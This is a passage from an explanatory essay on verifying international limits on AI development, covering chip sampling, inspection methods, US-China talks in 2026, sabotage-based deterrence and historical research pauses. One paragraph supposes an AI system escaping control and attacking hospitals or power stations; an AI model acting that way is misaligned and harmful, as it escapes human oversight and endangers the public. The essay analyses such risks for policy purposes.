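Sampling makes inspection practical. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors who check 50 chips at random have an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 32,000, and checking 100 raises the chance to 96%. The calculation assumes that the chips record their activity accurately and that the country has declared them, so sampling would not detect a run in a secret data centre.

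In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed, so a secret data centre may be more useful than its size suggests but still slow to build a lead. A country that hid 5% of its research chips would progress at about 22% of its full speed, and would need more than 13 months to gain three months on a rival that had stopped. If it hid 20%, it would need less than seven months. Inspectors could therefore miss some chips, but they would have to find a large hidden stock within months. Game theory also supports fast detection, because slow detection makes cheating more attractive.

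| Method | What works now | What is unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | A few factories make the most advanced chips, so new ones are fairly easy to count | A full record of chips already sold or smuggled |
| Satellite images and power use | They show where large data centres are and roughly how big | They do not show what the chips are computing |
| Inspection of data centres | Inspectors can count and seal equipment, as they do at nuclear sites | Examining AI work without exposing commercial and military secrets |
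| Monitoring of training runs | Cloud companies can see how much computing power a customer uses | Proof of what a run trained that a rival state would accept |
| Controls built into chips | Chips can help to confirm their approximate location | Resistance to a government that owns the chips and can take them apart |
| Whistleblowers and spies | They have exposed secret weapons programmes | Anyone coming forward in time |
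| Embedded evaluators | They have begun work at Anthropic | Access to Chinese companies or to military projects |

Existing methods can detect large facilities and track the supply of new chips, but nobody has shown that they can reliably distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work in another country's data centre. Governments could therefore agree fairly soon to declare their largest clusters and accept visits to count the chips, but a limit on how those chips may be used would take more research.

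Some of that work may happen for other reasons. Mowshowitz lists the Chip Security Act among three bills that Amodei supports. The version introduced in 2025 would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China, but the same technology could help verify an agreement with China. Beijing might not accept it, though, because a chip that sends information to the US government looks a lot like a spying device.

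Whistleblowers are the best hope of finding violations that leave no trace outside a building. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but whistleblowers are harder to protect inside a Chinese or American security agency. An agreement that relied mainly on them would be lopsided, because they would expose more of the cheating in the more open country.

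### The summit and the hotline

The United States and China held their first talks of Trump's second term on AI guardrails around Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The visit ended on 26 September with an agreement to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News reported that there were no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

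If an AI system escaped control and attacked a country's hospitals or power stations, another government could use a hotline to explain where the attack came from and that it was not an act of war. After 2026, such a call is no longer far-fetched. But a hotline places no limits on either government, and it works only if someone answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

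Trump ruled out closer cooperation on the same Saturday that the two governments announced the channel. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*. He added that a country in the lead does not "open it up" to the other. A president could refuse to share technology and still agree to limits. But Trump also refused that day to slow AI development, and he opposed global rules in November, which suggests that he would refuse limits too.

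By late 2026, China had offered to coordinate on safety but not to limit capabilities. The United States had offered neither a limit nor any easing of its chip controls, so the obstacle was not simply that China refused to talk. Nobody has tested whether China would accept a specific, verifiable slowdown, because the United States has not proposed one.

### Threatening sabotage

If governments cannot agree to slow down, each might still stop the others by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes this threat and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It should deter states from seeking dominance through AI if they all know that an attempt would bring sabotage.

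The paper argues that this is already roughly the situation, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend. It recommends that states make the situation more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The threat doesn't depend on trust or a treaty. It might make a treaty more attractive, though, since most governments would rather admit inspectors than risk a missile attack.

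One objection, made by Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states may not be able to see what they are supposed to deter. Unlike a nuclear missile launch, a breakthrough in algorithms may show no sign outside the laboratory, so a government could miss a real bid for superintelligence.

The nuclear comparison is also weaker than the name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatens to strike back after an attack, so it can wait until it is sure it has been attacked. With AI, a state has to strike first, before its rival's project succeeds, and it can never be sure how much time remains. This favours early attacks, especially in a crisis.

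Past attacks on nuclear programmes delayed them without stopping them. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in greater secrecy. An AI developer can recover faster than Iran or Iraq could, because it regularly saves copies of a model during training and can resume from the last good one. An attacker would have to keep coming back or destroy the chips, so quiet sabotage could escalate towards open war. The threat of sabotage may help make a reckless government hesitate, but sabotage is a poor way to gain the year or two that Amodei wants, because researchers would have to do their safety work under attack.

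### Have rivals ever stopped?

People who reject a joint slowdown often say that rivals never stop. Three cases from the twentieth century show that they sometimes do.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. Competing laboratories in several countries complied, and nobody has found a clear violation. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

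The moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the best example of a pause that did what its supporters wanted. It was short, covered specified experiments, and ended when researchers had safeguards to replace it. The pause gave scientists time to design those safeguards, which shows that safeguards and a pause need not be alternatives.

But the field was small, and most of the researchers depended on public grants they could lose. Little money was at stake until companies began trying to make insulin with the new methods. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved DNA. AI companies already operate commercially, with far more money at stake, and no funding agency can discipline them.

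The nuclear test moratorium involved more dangerous rivals. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March 1958, and the United States and Britain stopped testing that autumn. After two final Soviet tests in early November, none of the three exploded a nuclear weapon for almost three years. They had no treaty and no inspectors on one another's territory, though distant instruments could detect large explosions. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960.

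The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. It carried out more than 50 explosions by early November, including the largest in history, and had evidently prepared for them while the halt was still in force. The United States resumed testing two weeks later, and countries carried out more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year. Critics of an AI pause predict this kind of jump, which in this case followed an informal halt with no agreed way to end it.

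Still, talks continued, and in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree how many inspections to allow each year; the Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. The treaty banned the tests that governments could check from a distance, and underground testing continued. An AI agreement would probably follow the same pattern, covering huge data centres first and research on algorithms last, if at all. Even the data centres would be harder to check than nuclear tests, because AI has no equivalent of the seismic wave or the radioactive cloud.

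The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a country can secretly break a treaty that has no inspectors. The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, and the treaty opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union was one of its main sponsors, but then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989 and revealed much of the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

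The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest historical evidence for the first step of the competition argument, because a rival did carry on, on a vast scale, for more than a decade before whistleblowers exposed it. The later steps fit the history less well. Stopping did not make the United States lose the Cold War or come under Soviet control. It did little harm because, as American leaders had judged, biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones. Frontier AI is useful for almost everything, from medicine to war, so a country that kept its promise while the other cheated could lose much more.
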